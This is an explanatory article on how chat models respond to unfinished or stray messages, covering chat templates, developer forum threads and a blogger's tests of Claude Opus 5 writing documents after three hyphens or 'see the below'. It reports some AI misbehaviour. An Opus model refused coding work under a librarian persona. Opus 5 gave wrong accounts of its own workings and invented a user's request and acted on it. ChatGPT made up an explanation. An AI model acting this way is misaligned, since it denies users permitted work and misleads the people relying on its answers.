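# How chat models complete unfinished user messages, and whether system prompts can stop it

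## How a chat model tells a finished message from an unfinished one

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to reply to a person's messages in a conversation. Unlike most messages, an unfinished message lacks something the model needs to answer it. It may break off in the middle, refer to something that is not there, or give only part of what the task needs. Chat models often respond by supplying the missing part themselves.

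Suppose someone accidentally sends the message "How much ibuprofen can I give my". The model can continue the user's text as if it were writing the same document, adding "six-year-old? She weighs 20 kilos and has a fever." It can guess the missing part and reply as an assistant, for instance by giving the usual adult dose. It can ask a clarifying question, such as "Who is it for?" Or it can wait for the rest of the sentence, though this is awkward in an ordinary chat app, which calls the model every time someone presses send and shows whatever comes back.

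Continuing the user's message looks the strangest of these replies, but guessing the rest is the one that could hurt somebody. If a question about an ibuprofen dose breaks off before saying who it is for, a confident adult dose looks like a real answer, unlike a continued question, even though the next word might have been "toddler" or "dog" (ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs). Guessing is also easier to justify than continuing, because many guesses are right. A person who types "what's the capital of Franc" does not want a clarifying question.

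### One long string of text

A chat model may continue a user's question partly because developers build it from a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The training text is mostly web pages, along with books, papers and computer code. The model learns from it to give every possible next token a probability. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

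Stopping works the same way, because "the text ends here" is one more candidate on the list. Let x be the prompt, g what the model has written so far, and q(v | g, x) the probability that token v comes next. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) proves that choosing from the whole list at once is equivalent to making two choices in a row. The model first stops with probability q(end | g, x). If it does not stop, it writes token v with probability q(v | g, x) / (1 − q(end | g, x)). So at every point in a text, a language model gives an estimate of how likely the text is to end there. After "How much ibuprofen can I give my", that estimate should be close to zero, and a base model will keep writing.

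Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant that takes turns and follows instructions. The model is still a text predictor. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used software library for language models, states that all such models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". Post-training adds a format and trains the model extensively on it. Special tokens called role markers label each stretch of text as system, user or assistant. An end-of-turn token closes each message and indicates whose turn is next.

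The guide shows a short conversation as the model receives it, in a single run of text. Each turn opens with a marker showing whether the user or the assistant is speaking, and each finished turn closes with an end-of-turn token. The user says "Hi there!", the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!", and the user asks "Can I ask a question?" The text ends with an assistant marker that has nothing after it. The model then predicts what comes next. In post-training, an assistant's reply always followed that marker, so the model writes one. When it produces an end-of-turn token, the software stops generating text and returns the turn to the user.

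Without the marker at the very end, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A programmer who leaves out the setting that adds the marker can therefore cause this even when the user's message is finished. Developers can also make a model continue a message on purpose, using another setting that removes the end-of-turn token from the last message. They use it to write the first few characters of the assistant's reply and have the model supply the rest.

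These markers have no natural meaning. A chat model has learned what tends to follow them, and it has no other notion of a turn. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built from the same base model, use different markers, and each performs far worse with the other's. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* says that Google puts markers around every conversation when post-training Gemma, its family of downloadable models, and expects the same markers when people use the model.

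The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the model's maker places before the conversation, goes into the same string. In Hugging Face's example, the system prompt is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in that style. The instruction has its own role marker, but the model receives it as text, just like the question. Some models have no marker for system prompts. Google designed the earlier Gemma models for only two roles, user and model, and added a system role in Gemma 4, according to *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. A system prompt can affect how a model handles unfinished messages only by making some continuations of the string more likely than others.

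### Sent is not the same as finished

Chat software adds an end-of-turn token to each message a user sends. In Hugging Face's library, one function puts the role marker before the message and the end-of-turn token after it, whatever the message says. "How much ibuprofen can I give my" therefore gets the same end-of-turn token as a finished question. The token records that the user pressed send, and no token in the format records whether they had finished their thought.

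The short conversation above illustrates this. "Can I ask a question?" is a complete, correctly punctuated sentence, but it doesn't contain the question the person wants to ask. "Go ahead" is a good reply, because a model that went straight to an answer would have to invent the question first.

In the ibuprofen message, the words make it almost certain that another word will follow, but the token ends the turn anyway. That mismatch is fairly good evidence that the message broke off by accident, and all of that evidence is in the model's input. The format does not determine what should come after a mismatch, so the model has to learn that from examples in post-training. If the assistant in those examples nearly always answers whatever arrives, an answer is the most likely continuation, even after a mismatch.

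### Completion traps

Post-training has to overcome a base model's tendency to extend a prompt when it should answer it. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem, which they call "completion traps", while measuring how post-training changes the variety of what models write. They compared the base and post-trained versions of three open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each version wrote 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task.

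The example prompt, an exercise in creative problem-solving, asks for an original solution to the troubles of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a 15-hour course load. It ends by saying that Clara does not know how to solve her problem. The request is complete, but none of the three base models offered a solution. Llama's wrote, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" Gemma's wrote that good ideas would earn partial credit and that creativity would count. Qwen's wrote, "In order to entice donors, you would like to take the following approach:".

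Two of these make sense as text. A paragraph about a struggling student could come from a workbook, where a question would follow, or from an assignment sheet, where the marking rules would follow. The donors are harder to explain. Hardly anything in a base model's training text is a request addressed to the model. The text is mostly documents, and a document that ends on Clara's problem looks as if more should follow, so a base model can mistake a finished message for an unfinished document.

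A model can also stop when it should continue. Many of the coding prompts ended with the mark that closes a block of code, and the base models frequently returned nothing. The researchers think the models treated the mark as the end of a document, and they had to delete it by hand from the prompts before they could get any code to study. Formatting marks can still cause unexpected output after post-training. When given only a line of three hyphens, Claude Opus 5, a much newer chat model, wrote a short story.

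Post-training fixes most of this, including the failure to stop. Gemma's base model reached the study's 4,000-token cap in 4.3 per cent of its coding replies, the worst rate in the study. Among the post-trained versions the worst rate was 0.12 per cent, and in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task no reply reached the cap. Cheng and colleagues describe the completion traps with examples and the word "frequently" but give no count, so it is hard to say what share of base-model replies they made up. The models are also small, though the explanation depends only on what the training text looks like, not on model size.

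More interesting for the accidental sender is a mistake that the post-trained models made. In the sentence-completion task the researchers gave them an unfinished sentence and wanted the rest of it. The sentence arrived as a user message, with the usual markers around it, and the models often remarked on the scene, offered to say more about it or asked what the user wanted. Somebody who had pressed send too early would have been glad of that last reply. The researchers counted it as an error, because this time the person at the other end really did want the model to continue. A broken-off sentence with no instruction attached could be an accident or an assignment, and a model that never continued would fail the people who had set the assignment. (Cheng and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before its visible reply, so their results leave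 open whether reasoning would have helped it tell the two apart.)

### Half-questions on OpenAI's forum

Developers ran into the same fault years earlier, when they built chatbots on models that had no chat format. Before March 2023, OpenAI's models were available to programs through an API (an interface for calling a model directly, often with no system prompt) that took a string of plain text and returned more text. A developer who wanted a conversation typed labels such as "Human:" into the string, with no guarantee that the model would follow them.

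In *Weird symbols at the beginning of the answer*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum that probably opened a little before March 2023, a user sent the model text-davinci-003 the line "Human: Hi, my name is Chronos", without a full stop. The model first finished the user's sentence by adding the full stop, then left a blank line and gave Chronos a friendly greeting. Another participant had seen it add a comma and another sentence. Ending the prompt with a full stop fixed the problem for some participants, and a full stop with two newlines fixed it for others. One of them also got cleaner replies by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into picking each token. Someone had asked ChatGPT for the reason, and it gave a made-up explanation that the stray characters were "response prefixes" which added emphasis.

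In *How to stop openai from completing the prompt*, a thread whose last post dates from March 1, 2023, a developer describes a chatbot that sometimes received only half of a question. The model would complete the question and then answer it, and the answer was "completely off". The developer asked whether the model could be made to respond only to complete prompts and otherwise ask the user to clarify. Another user replied "Not really", but said that adding a newline after the prompt would stop the model from completing it. The developer was delighted that it was so simple.

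A newline at the end of a prompt matters because of where newlines occur in the text a model learns from. They are rare inside sentences but common after a heading, a paragraph or a question on a web page, where something new follows, such as the answer. When a prompt ends with "my name is Chronos" and nothing else, the most likely next token is the full stop that ends the sentence. When a newline follows those words, the model is more likely to start a new piece of text instead of continuing the sentence. The newline served as a makeshift end-of-turn token. It was a weak one, since newlines also occur in the middle of poems, addresses and lists, whereas a real end-of-turn token is used only to mark the end of a turn.

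The developer wanted the model to ask a clarifying question, however, and the newline did not make it do so. The person who suggested the newline said the model would "try to answer whatever was attempted as a question", which means it would guess what the user meant instead of continuing the message. For a bot whose answers were already completely off, this may even have been a step backwards, because users could no longer see the made-up half of the question in the reply and spot the mistake.

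In *I need help telling ai not to complete the users prompt*, also undated and probably from before March 2023, another developer had put "do not auto complete" and a stop marker into a helper bot's prompt, without success. A stop sequence worked. OpenAI explains that this is a string chosen by the developer; when the model is about to produce it, generation ends, and the string is left out of the reply. A stop sequence cuts the text off whatever the model predicts, whereas an instruction has to change the prediction, which this one failed to do. One phrase failing in one bot proves very little about instructions in general, and the models of the time followed them much less reliably than current ones. When a user sends half a question, a stop sequence can cut off text that the model writes past a certain point, but it can't make the model ask the user a clarifying question.

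The format changed on the day of that last post about the newline. *1st March 2023*, an entry in Willison's (2023) blog of software links, recorded the arrival of gpt-3.5-turbo in the API at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new one took a sequence of messages, which the software still turned into a string of tokens. Developers no longer had to mark the end of a message themselves.

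In *How do i stop gpt 3.5 finishing asked question*, a thread that ran until November 3, 2023, a developer using gpt-3.5-turbo still reported that the model finished nearly every question before answering, by adding a word or punctuation. Given "can you help", it added "me?" and then answered. It sometimes repeated parts of the prompt too. Other users suspected the developer's set-up and asked which API address the program used and whether it was calling the "instruct" version of the model, which took plain text. The developer insisted it was 3.5 Turbo but never posted the exact messages, and the thread ended with sample code but no diagnosis. A fault in the set-up seems the more likely explanation, because the symptoms closely match those of text-davinci-003, but it is not the only possible one.

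### Three kinds of unfinished message

The ibuprofen question broke off. Other messages are unfinished in ways that leave the sentence intact, and they need different treatment.

A user may mean to send "Summarise the report below" without realising that the report is missing. The sentence is grammatical and needs no completing, so a newline or end-of-turn token makes no difference. To notice the missing report, the model has to compare what the message mentions with what the conversation contains. A clarifying question is almost always the right response, because the model can't guess the contents of a report it never received, and waiting doesn't help when the user believes the report was sent.

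Other messages only lack detail, like "Write a speech for my sister's wedding". The sentence is complete, and nothing it refers to is missing. Whether the model needs more information depends on the task and, to some extent, on the person. The sister's name surely matters, the length may matter, and the choice of jokes hardly matters. Guessing is reasonable in such cases, because a draft with a blank for the name can be more useful than five questions, and the user can correct it. Guessing the missing details would be alarming if the request were to transfer money to a sister.

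The line between finished and unfinished messages is not sharp. The message "can you help" may have broken off before "me", or it may be a whole sentence from someone who has not yet said what the help is for. When the model added "me?", it fixed grammar that readers could already follow, but the message still didn't say what the user needed help with.

A developer who writes one rule for all of these messages will get some of them wrong. "If the message seems cut off, wait for the rest" suits the half-typed question but leaves the user with the missing report without a reply. "Make a reasonable assumption and proceed" suits the wedding speech but could lead the model to make up a summary of the missing report. "If anything is missing, ask" works for both the ibuprofen message and the missing report. But almost every request leaves something out, so if a user just wanted a limerick, a model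 that followed this rule literally would first ask about the subject, tone and occasion.

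## Claude Opus 5 and the message of three hyphens

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026, often replied to a message of three hyphens by writing a document, such as a short story, an essay, a protocol specification or a transcript of an invented interview. The message contains no request, so a short clarifying question is about the only sensible reply.

By July 27, users of the social network X were sharing screenshots of a closely related fault, and one of them guessed that a divider of spaced hyphens made Claude treat the user's turn as unfinished. That night a technology blogger sent Opus 5 three plain hyphens through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, and received a 10,601-character story about a woman named Marisol. The blogger measured the fault the next day with 649 calls on Bedrock and 720 on Anthropic's own API, and described the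 results in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things. The Bedrock calls had no system prompt.

### Which messages set it off

The blogger first made 72 calls with various short strings of punctuation and compared the average length of the replies. When Opus 5 asks what the user meant, its reply is about a hundred tokens or fewer, so a much higher average indicates that it was writing documents.

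| Message | Mean reply, in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | documents |
| ten hyphens | 1,399 | documents |
| `---` | 1,326 | documents |
| `___` | 666 | documents |
| `===` | 464 | documents |
| `***` | 254 | documents |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, a vertical bar, `...`, `1.`, `>` | 84 to 223 | no documents |
| `--` | 96 | the model remarks that the message looks empty |
| `-` | 91 | the same |
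| "hi" | 34 | a normal reply |

Several of these scraps have a meaning in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text that chat models use constantly. Two hash signs start a heading, and three hyphens on a line of their own draw a horizontal rule. The blogger concluded that the trigger depends on Markdown's grammar, because three hyphens make a rule and two do not. The HTML code for the same rule, `<hr>`, had no effect.

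I doubt that grammar explains all the results, since other rows of the table don't fit. In Markdown a lone `>` opens a quotation, `1.` opens a numbered list and a single hyphen opens a bulleted one, but none of them produced documents. A row of equals signs did, although it means nothing in Markdown without a line of text above it. A looser explanation fits more of the table. In plain-text files, people put hash signs and long rows of hyphens or equals signs above a new section, and a good deal of text usually follows. The newline that developers on OpenAI's forum added to their prompts worked for a similar reason, but had the opposite effect.

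The exact order of the rows means little, because the blogger tried at least fifteen different messages in 72 calls, fewer than five calls each on average, and the replies varied enormously in length. Ten identical calls with three hyphens returned anything from 17 to 4,867 tokens, and every reply ended normally. A single reply of 4,867 tokens adds more than 970 to an average over five calls. The 254 tokens for three asterisks are close to the 223 at the top of the harmless group, so I wouldn't conclude much from that row. The gap between about a hundred tokens and well over a thousand is harder to attribute to chance.

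The spread in length makes sense for a model that picks one token at a time. A reply that starts with "It looks like your message" will almost certainly be a short question, while one that starts with the title of a story will probably go on to tell the story. Chance in the first few tokens can therefore determine whether the reply runs to two sentences or several pages. Anthropic's API customers pay by the token, and at the averages in the table, a reply to three hyphens cost almost fourteen times as much as a reply to two hyphens.

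### Continuing the user's own characters

Some replies began in the middle of a word or clause. One opened with "'d like you to write", and another with ": 8-bit and 16-bit". The blogger considered whether the software that puts role markers around messages was leaking stray text into the replies, or whether the model was continuing what the user had typed.

To separate them, the blogger sent three hyphens followed, on the next line, by "layout: post". Blog files often begin this way, with a block of settings called front matter, in which each line has a name, a colon and a value. One reply began `_id: n8_dev_ux_004`, which is gibberish by itself but directly after the user's last word makes `post_id: n8_dev_ux_004`, a believable next setting. Other replies began with `_title:` and `_categories:`, which also attach to "post". Another reply opened with ": draft", went on to front matter for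 an unfinished poem, and included a comment on whether the poem was about the house or its author. Stray text from the software would not keep fitting onto the user's last word.

The blogger concluded that a serving fault was not the cause. The test rules out leaked text, but a missing assistant marker, another kind of serving fault, could produce a reply like `_id:`. The better evidence against a missing marker is that two hyphens got a sensible reply and "hi" got a normal one, whereas a missing marker should have affected every message. The blogger also found the problem on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, which run on different serving systems, though both presumably use Anthropic's message format.

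So the fault was most likely in the model. After certain messages, it gave a high probability to tokens that continue the user's text, even though the markers showed the user's turn had ended. Only someone who can see the full string that Opus 5 receives could rule out a stranger cause, such as software that treats a line of three hyphens as a special case.

Ordinary prose gave a very different result. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", the model replied in all 12 calls that the message seemed to have been cut off. When a similar cut came inside front matter, in the line "title: The Carto", the model carried on with text such as ": The Cartographer's Confession". (This continuation is less exact than `post_id`, because strictly finishing the word would have meant starting with "grapher".) Opus 5 could evidently tell that a message had broken off, and it did so reliably when the message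 looked like something a person was typing, but it tended to continue text that looked like part of a file.

This is mostly good news for people who press send too early, because their half-typed messages are usually prose, and Opus 5 handled cut-off prose far better than the older models described on OpenAI's forum. But the blogger tested only one sentence, from the best-known typing exercise in English, and cut it in the middle of a word. A message that breaks off between words, such as "How much ibuprofen can I give my", may be harder to recognise as unfinished. Even for the sentence tested, 12 successes out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound).

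A program is probably the most likely sender of a bare heading or divider. A developer's script might put a heading above a customer's document and send both to the model. If the document fails to load, the script sends only the heading, and it may then store the model's made-up document as if it had come from the customer's file.

### Why so many cartographers?

Other chat models usually treat a scrap of text as a message if it has the usual role markers. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models 36 short prompts with no particular subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Some prompts were only punctuation. They deliberately left out the role markers, and the models continued the text with mathematics problems, computer code, fiction, Bible verses and exam questions. When they put the markers back, the models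 often replied with a short clarifying question. For example, the reply to "Let's think step by step." was "What would you like to think through step by step?"

Opus 5 had the markers and still wrote documents much of the time. The comparison is rough, because Kwon and Zou don't count the replies with markers, and their example contains words rather than just three hyphens. They also don't report how the open models answer three hyphens in a normal chat.

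Opus 5 kept returning to mapmakers in its replies to the three hyphens, which suggests that the message had not turned it back into a base model. Of 160 early replies, 14 had a first line containing "cartograph". The blogger also sent unfinished titles and counted how often the model completed them with something absent or lost. It did so for "The Cartographer of" in 10 of 12 calls, with words such as "Vanished" and "Unwritten". It did the same in 15 of 24 calls for "The Archivist of" and 13 of 24 for "The Librarian of", but in only 4 of 24 for "The Blacksmith of" and none for "The Cobbler of", using place names instead. The blogger thinks the model associates absence with people who record things and not with people who make things.

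Whatever the reason, a base model drawing on the whole range of its training text would be unlikely to favor one profession so strongly. Output this narrow is more typical of post-trained models.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a post-trained model with its base version, using fifty completions of each of eight open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food". The post-trained model settled on fewer topics in every domain. Kwon and Zou saw something similar when they asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most answers made time a river or a weaver when the prompt had role markers, but the same models also used mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows when it didn't. These results suggest that Opus 5 was still drawing on its post-training when it wrote its stories, and that its mistake was treating the message as the start of a document.

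### Answering a user who did not exist

In two of the Bedrock runs, Opus 5 generated a user message and then replied to it. One message was a touching account of learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and it broke off at "Am I". The model then produced the tag that normally opens its thinking and reasoned about the text as if a user had sent it. It treated the message as cut off, took the intended question to be "Am I being ridiculous?", and gave advice about the dough that the blogger considered good.

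Once the model has written text that reads like a user's message, a reply is the likely continuation, and only the role markers show that no user wrote it. Opus 5 recognized that the invented message was unfinished, but it guessed the missing question instead of asking for it. Advice about mooncakes is harmless, but an invented request matters more when the model can act on it, for example by sending emails or running commands.

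Markers and tags of this kind leaked into the visible text in about 1 per cent of the blogger's runs. In one, with thinking switched off, the reply opened with a thinking tag, and the model correctly reasoned that the message was empty and it should ask for clarification. It drafted a good two-sentence reply within 1,500 characters, but then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, along with "Ship." and "Emit.", each on its own line. It produced more than 5,000 characters, all of which the user would have paid for, before it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had already drafted.

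Loops are common when models write without role markers. Kwon and Zou found repetitive text in 6.8 per cent of their samples, and more than 96 per cent of those loops continued until the model hit the token limit, whereas Opus 5 got out of its loop.

### What a system prompt changed

The blogger sent a message of three hyphens through Anthropic's API with different system prompts, with and without thinking. The API offers an adaptive mode, in which the model decides how much to think. The longer prompt told the model that it was Claude, an AI assistant, chatting with a user through a messaging interface.

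| System prompt | Thinking | Calls that produced a document |
|---|---|---|
| None | not stated | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| None | adaptive | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | adaptive | 1 of 12 |
| Chatting with a user through a messaging interface | not stated | 0 of 24 |

Neither thinking nor the short prompt made any visible difference alone, but together they nearly eliminated the documents. Because each group had only twelve calls, we used Fisher's exact test to check how easily chance could produce such a result by counting the possible outcomes. The two groups with the short prompt contain 24 calls, ten of which produced documents. If thinking had no effect, every set of ten calls was equally likely to be the one that produced documents, and there are 1,961,256 such sets.

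Nine documents in the group without thinking and one in the other can occur in 220 × 12 = 2,640 ways. The only more lopsided split in the same direction, ten and none, can occur in 66 ways. Counting equally uneven splits in the opposite direction doubles the total:

p = 2 × (2,640 + 66) / 1,961,256 ≈ 0.0028

If thinking had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 360 experiments, which agrees with the blogger's p-value of 0.003. That would be good evidence if this were the only comparison and it had been planned in advance. But the blogger ran thirteen different probes in a day, most likely with several comparisons in each, and some striking results will turn up by luck. If we apply a simple correction and multiply p by the number of comparisons, this result would stay under the usual threshold of 0.05 for up to 18 comparisons.

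The evidence for the messaging prompt is stronger. With it, the model wrote no documents in 24 calls. Compared with even the best result without a system prompt, 7 documents in 12 calls, the same test gives a p of about 0.0001. The prompt may still fail sometimes. If the model wrote a document with probability r, the chance of seeing none in 24 calls would be (1 − r)^24, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.117, so the true rate could be nearly 12 per cent. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, the blogger would have needed about 300 calls without a document.

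The figures also do not show that the messaging prompt works better than the short prompt with thinking. The two conditions produced one document in 36 calls, and if they were equally effective, there was a one-in-three chance that it would occur in the 12 calls using the short prompt with thinking. The messaging prompt may still be cheaper, since it adds a sentence or two of input, while thinking adds output that the customer pays for. But the blogger does not say whether thinking was on during the 24 calls with the messaging prompt, so it may have contributed to that result too.

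The results for thinking also differ between the two services. On Bedrock, the highest thinking setting seemed to fix the problem without a system prompt. Replies averaged 209 tokens, against 2,794 with thinking off, but the blogger made only four calls with each setting. On Anthropic's API, adaptive thinking without a system prompt had no effect. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide how much to think, so perhaps it hardly thought about a message of three hyphens, but four calls are too few to tell.

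Of the 720 calls on Anthropic's API, 10.7 per cent ended in a refusal rather than a document or a clarifying question, nearly all of them after unfinished documents. All 12 calls with the title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" ended in a refusal, but none did when the blogger removed the number or replaced the cartographer with a blacksmith. The blogger could not explain this. Some refused replies had used 45 to 70 tokens but showed only a hash sign, so the API had withheld text that the model had already written. The blogger reports that the model asked a clarifying question every time with the messaging prompt.

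### Why describing the situation may help

"You are a helpful assistant" describes who should reply, but not where the next piece of text comes from. Text that starts with three hyphens often comes from a file. If the system prompt states that a user is typing into a messaging app, the hyphens are much less likely to have come from a file and more likely to have been typed by accident.

Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds. The odds that the hyphens begin a document, as opposed to being somebody's message, are

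odds after seeing the hyphens = odds before seeing them × P(hyphens | document) / P(hyphens | message)

The ratio on the right is large, because many files contain a line of three hyphens and hardly anyone sends one as a chat message. The system prompt can't change that ratio much, but it can lower the odds before the hyphens arrive. In the blogger's results, 9 documents in 12 calls is odds of 3 to 1, and even the upper limit of 12 per cent for the messaging prompt is odds of roughly 1 to 7.5. On those figures, the messaging prompt cut the odds more than twentyfold. Nobody has looked inside Opus 5 to see whether it does anything like this calculation, so the rule is only a way of describing its behaviour.

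The same idea might explain why thinking needed some help from the system prompt. If the model starts by assuming it is in the middle of a file, it will probably reason about what to put in the file. Even a brief mention of an assistant makes it more likely to consider what a user could have wanted. The blogger offers much the same explanation.

Personas can change what Claude does. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested models by giving them a librarian persona in the system prompt and asking them for code. The persona stopped an Opus model from writing code in a fifth of cases and made it add disclaimers in most, but had practically no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The short prompt adds very little because post-training already makes the model "a helpful assistant", whereas a librarian is quite different. Other studies of personas have had mixed results. *Prompt Governance?* (2026),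 a review of work on system-level instructions, cites studies that found personas "brittle", and one that suggested their effect "might largely be random". A prompt that works on Opus 5 may have no effect on another company's model.

The blogger's two prompts differ in too many ways to show which difference affected the result. The longer one, which the blogger quotes only in part, names Claude, calls it an AI, and mentions a user, a chat and an interface. Any of these, including the name, could have made the difference. Testing "You are Claude" and "A user is chatting with you through a messaging interface" separately would be an easy way to find out, but the blogger reports no such test.

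Researchers already use similar prompts for other purposes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), twelve models held casual conversations. The study's system prompt gave each model's name and maker and said that it was chatting with a person. One model, Olmo Think, never received this prompt because the researchers' software sent it under a role that the model's chat template discarded, so the model ran under its default system prompt instead. A developer who adds a sentence about messaging should therefore check that it reaches the model.

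Anthropic's tests give another reason not to judge a model only by how it behaves without a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. None of the card's evaluations is devoted to blank or unfinished messages.

### How far to trust the study

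The study is by a single blogger and Opus 5, the model under test. Opus 5 ran the probes and drafted the analysis, while the blogger, by their own account, "mostly steered and paid the token bill". OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reviewed the findings and recalculated the Fisher tests, and its review led the blogger to drop two claims. By the end the blogger had withdrawn three hypotheses, about caching, leaked template text and escalation, and two claims that Opus 5 had made about its own workings. The blogger deserves credit for reporting these failures, but they also show how readily Opus 5 produced explanations that turned out to be wrong or unsupported when checked.

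The blogger writes that the model completed "The Cartographer of" with an absence twelve times out of twelve, but lists eleven examples and gives 10 of 12 in the table. The post also doesn't define "document", which matters if Opus 5 sorted the replies. However, a story of several thousand tokens is hard to confuse with a two-sentence question, so sorting errors probably did not produce the main result. The blogger has published the raw replies, so readers can recount them.

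The blogger also concluded that the fault did not weaken the model's safety training. This conclusion rested on two of the 1,369 runs, which is a weak test of safety. One was a long dialogue that argued against removing a model's constraints. In the other, Opus 5 rejected an instruction to be "Sydney", a persona with a hidden shadow self. In *What Claude saw below*, Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology, disagrees after generating several hundred replies to a related prompt, some of them very disturbing. Nicholls grants that the model retained knowledge of how Claude was supposed to behave, but found that it did not always behave that way.

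Nobody seems to have repeated the blogger's counts, though other people have reproduced the general fault. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a discussion thread from the summer of 2026, users tried "see the below" followed by a divider, a prompt that also caused trouble in the Claude app. One participant reported that it worked almost every time with reasoning switched off through OpenRouter, another service that offers many companies' models. Another reproduced it on Anthropic's developer platform with both Opus 5 and a model they called "Fable", without giving the version. The person who started the thread thought it worked on Opus 4.8 as well. These are anecdotes with no common method, but they make it unlikely that the fault was peculiar to the blogger's set-up.

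The study may no longer be repeatable on the same model. Nicholls could not trigger the related fault reliably on Opus 5 after August 2 and suspected that Anthropic had taken steps to fix it, though the company had made no public comment. There appears to be no published test of three hyphens on the later models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A developer who uses either model could run one cheaply by sending the message a few hundred times with their own system prompt.

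## "See the below": the same fault in the Claude app

In the last days of July 2026, users of the Claude app found that if they sent "see the below" with a divider underneath and nothing after it, Opus 5 often wrote the missing text itself. The app should have been safe from this three-hyphen fault, because a short prompt telling Opus 5 that it was chatting with a user had stopped the documents in Anthropic's API, and the app supplies a far longer system prompt to people who really are chatting.

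Unlike three bare hyphens, "See the below" is something a user might well send by accident, for instance if an email they tried to paste underneath didn't appear.

### From X to LessWrong

The X user merlindru started the public discussion on July 27 with a text that confused Opus 5 even with memory switched off. Memory is an app feature that adds a summary of a user's earlier conversations to new ones. The thread had 187,000 views by the next morning, according to Austin's Nerdy Things. On July 29 Matt Henderson posted the "see the below" version on X, and it spread to Reddit and to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. These dates come from the second version of Nicholls's essay. The first version put the discovery and Henderson's post each a day later, so the order of events is more certain than the exact days.

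The replies ranged from single words to poems, stories and long invented transcripts. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the LessWrong thread, one participant posted a reply that was an invented 28-turn conversation about whether a user should confront a brother over something from their childhood. It ends with the user going to bed at two in the morning. Another reply was a log in which an AI system tunes a neural network and worries that it is enjoying the work too much. Many replies were written as requests. One that Nicholls received introduced a story about a duck who likes to swim, then asked for a darker version with the sender's name at the end.

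Users could also choose the kind of text they got by naming it. The person who started the LessWrong thread got stories with "see the story below" and mathematical proofs with "see the math proof below", though the proofs were poor. This failed when the wording suggested a file. Perhaps the model detects a missing file more easily because attached files arrive in a recognisable form and pasted text doesn't.

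### Three hyphens or a long dash?

People who tried to repeat the test often used the wrong characters, because web software tends to replace typed hyphens with a typographic dash. Austin's Nerdy Things gives the input for one test as three hyphens followed by "layout: post", but the caption under the screenshot shows a single long dash. Nicholls's essay on Substack, a newsletter site, lists two hyphens among the strings that did not cause the fault. LessWrong's copy of the essay replaces the two hyphens with a long dash and removes the spaces on either side.

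Those missing spaces help clarify the LessWrong thread, which prints the prompt as "see the below" with a long dash on the next line. One participant got only normal replies until somebody advised using one character in place of another. The advice was almost certainly to type hyphens instead of a dash. Both characters now appear as long dashes, but the first has no spaces around it, like the converted hyphens in Nicholls's essay, while the second still has a space before it. After reading the advice, two people reported that they could reproduce the fault.

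It is less certain how many hyphens they typed. In the API tests, three hyphens triggered the fault and two did not, so the most likely trigger is "see the below", a line break and three hyphens. In Markdown, three hyphens directly under a line of text turn that line into a heading, which suggests that more text will follow, just as a dividing rule does. The hyphens seem to contribute heavily to the fault, since one participant found that "see the below" rarely triggered it alone.

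A real em dash may also trigger the fault, though less often. Nicholls says in words that the prompt ends with an em dash, and software would not have changed those words. Nicholls's first attempt failed, but later ones with the same prompt succeeded.

### What saved memories did to the replies

On that first attempt, Opus 5 correctly told Nicholls that no file, text or image had arrived. Nicholls pressed retry, and the model wrote a short biography of their late father, Peter Nicholls, who co-created *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. The facts were right, although Nicholls remembered telling Claude only the father's name and profession. The model could have learned the rest from its training text, which is likely to mention a well-known critic.

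"See the below" gives hardly any clue to what should follow, so the saved memories can strongly influence the continuation. Nicholls, who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, had often discussed this research with Claude. Over several days, Nicholls generated several hundred replies to the prompt and variants of it. People and projects from the memories repeatedly appeared in the wrong roles. In one reply, *The Lancet Psychiatry* rejected a paper about an experiment that Nicholls had never run. In others, a character called Luke (Nicholls's first name) had delusions instead of studying them. In one of these, Luke had been awake for 31 hours and found everything extremely clear.

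Nicholls's brother Tom, a co-author who also appeared in the replies, pointed out that the invented Luke didn't sound like the real one. Nicholls thinks this is because the memories are summaries, which record what a user talked about but not how they write.

Some of the replies were distressing. The worst narrated an overdose in Luke's voice, then switched to Claude's and urged Luke to wake someone or call an ambulance. Nicholls attributes such material to their memories, which were full of research on delusions, and to Claude's post-training, which has made it attentive to signs of psychological risk, perhaps too attentive.

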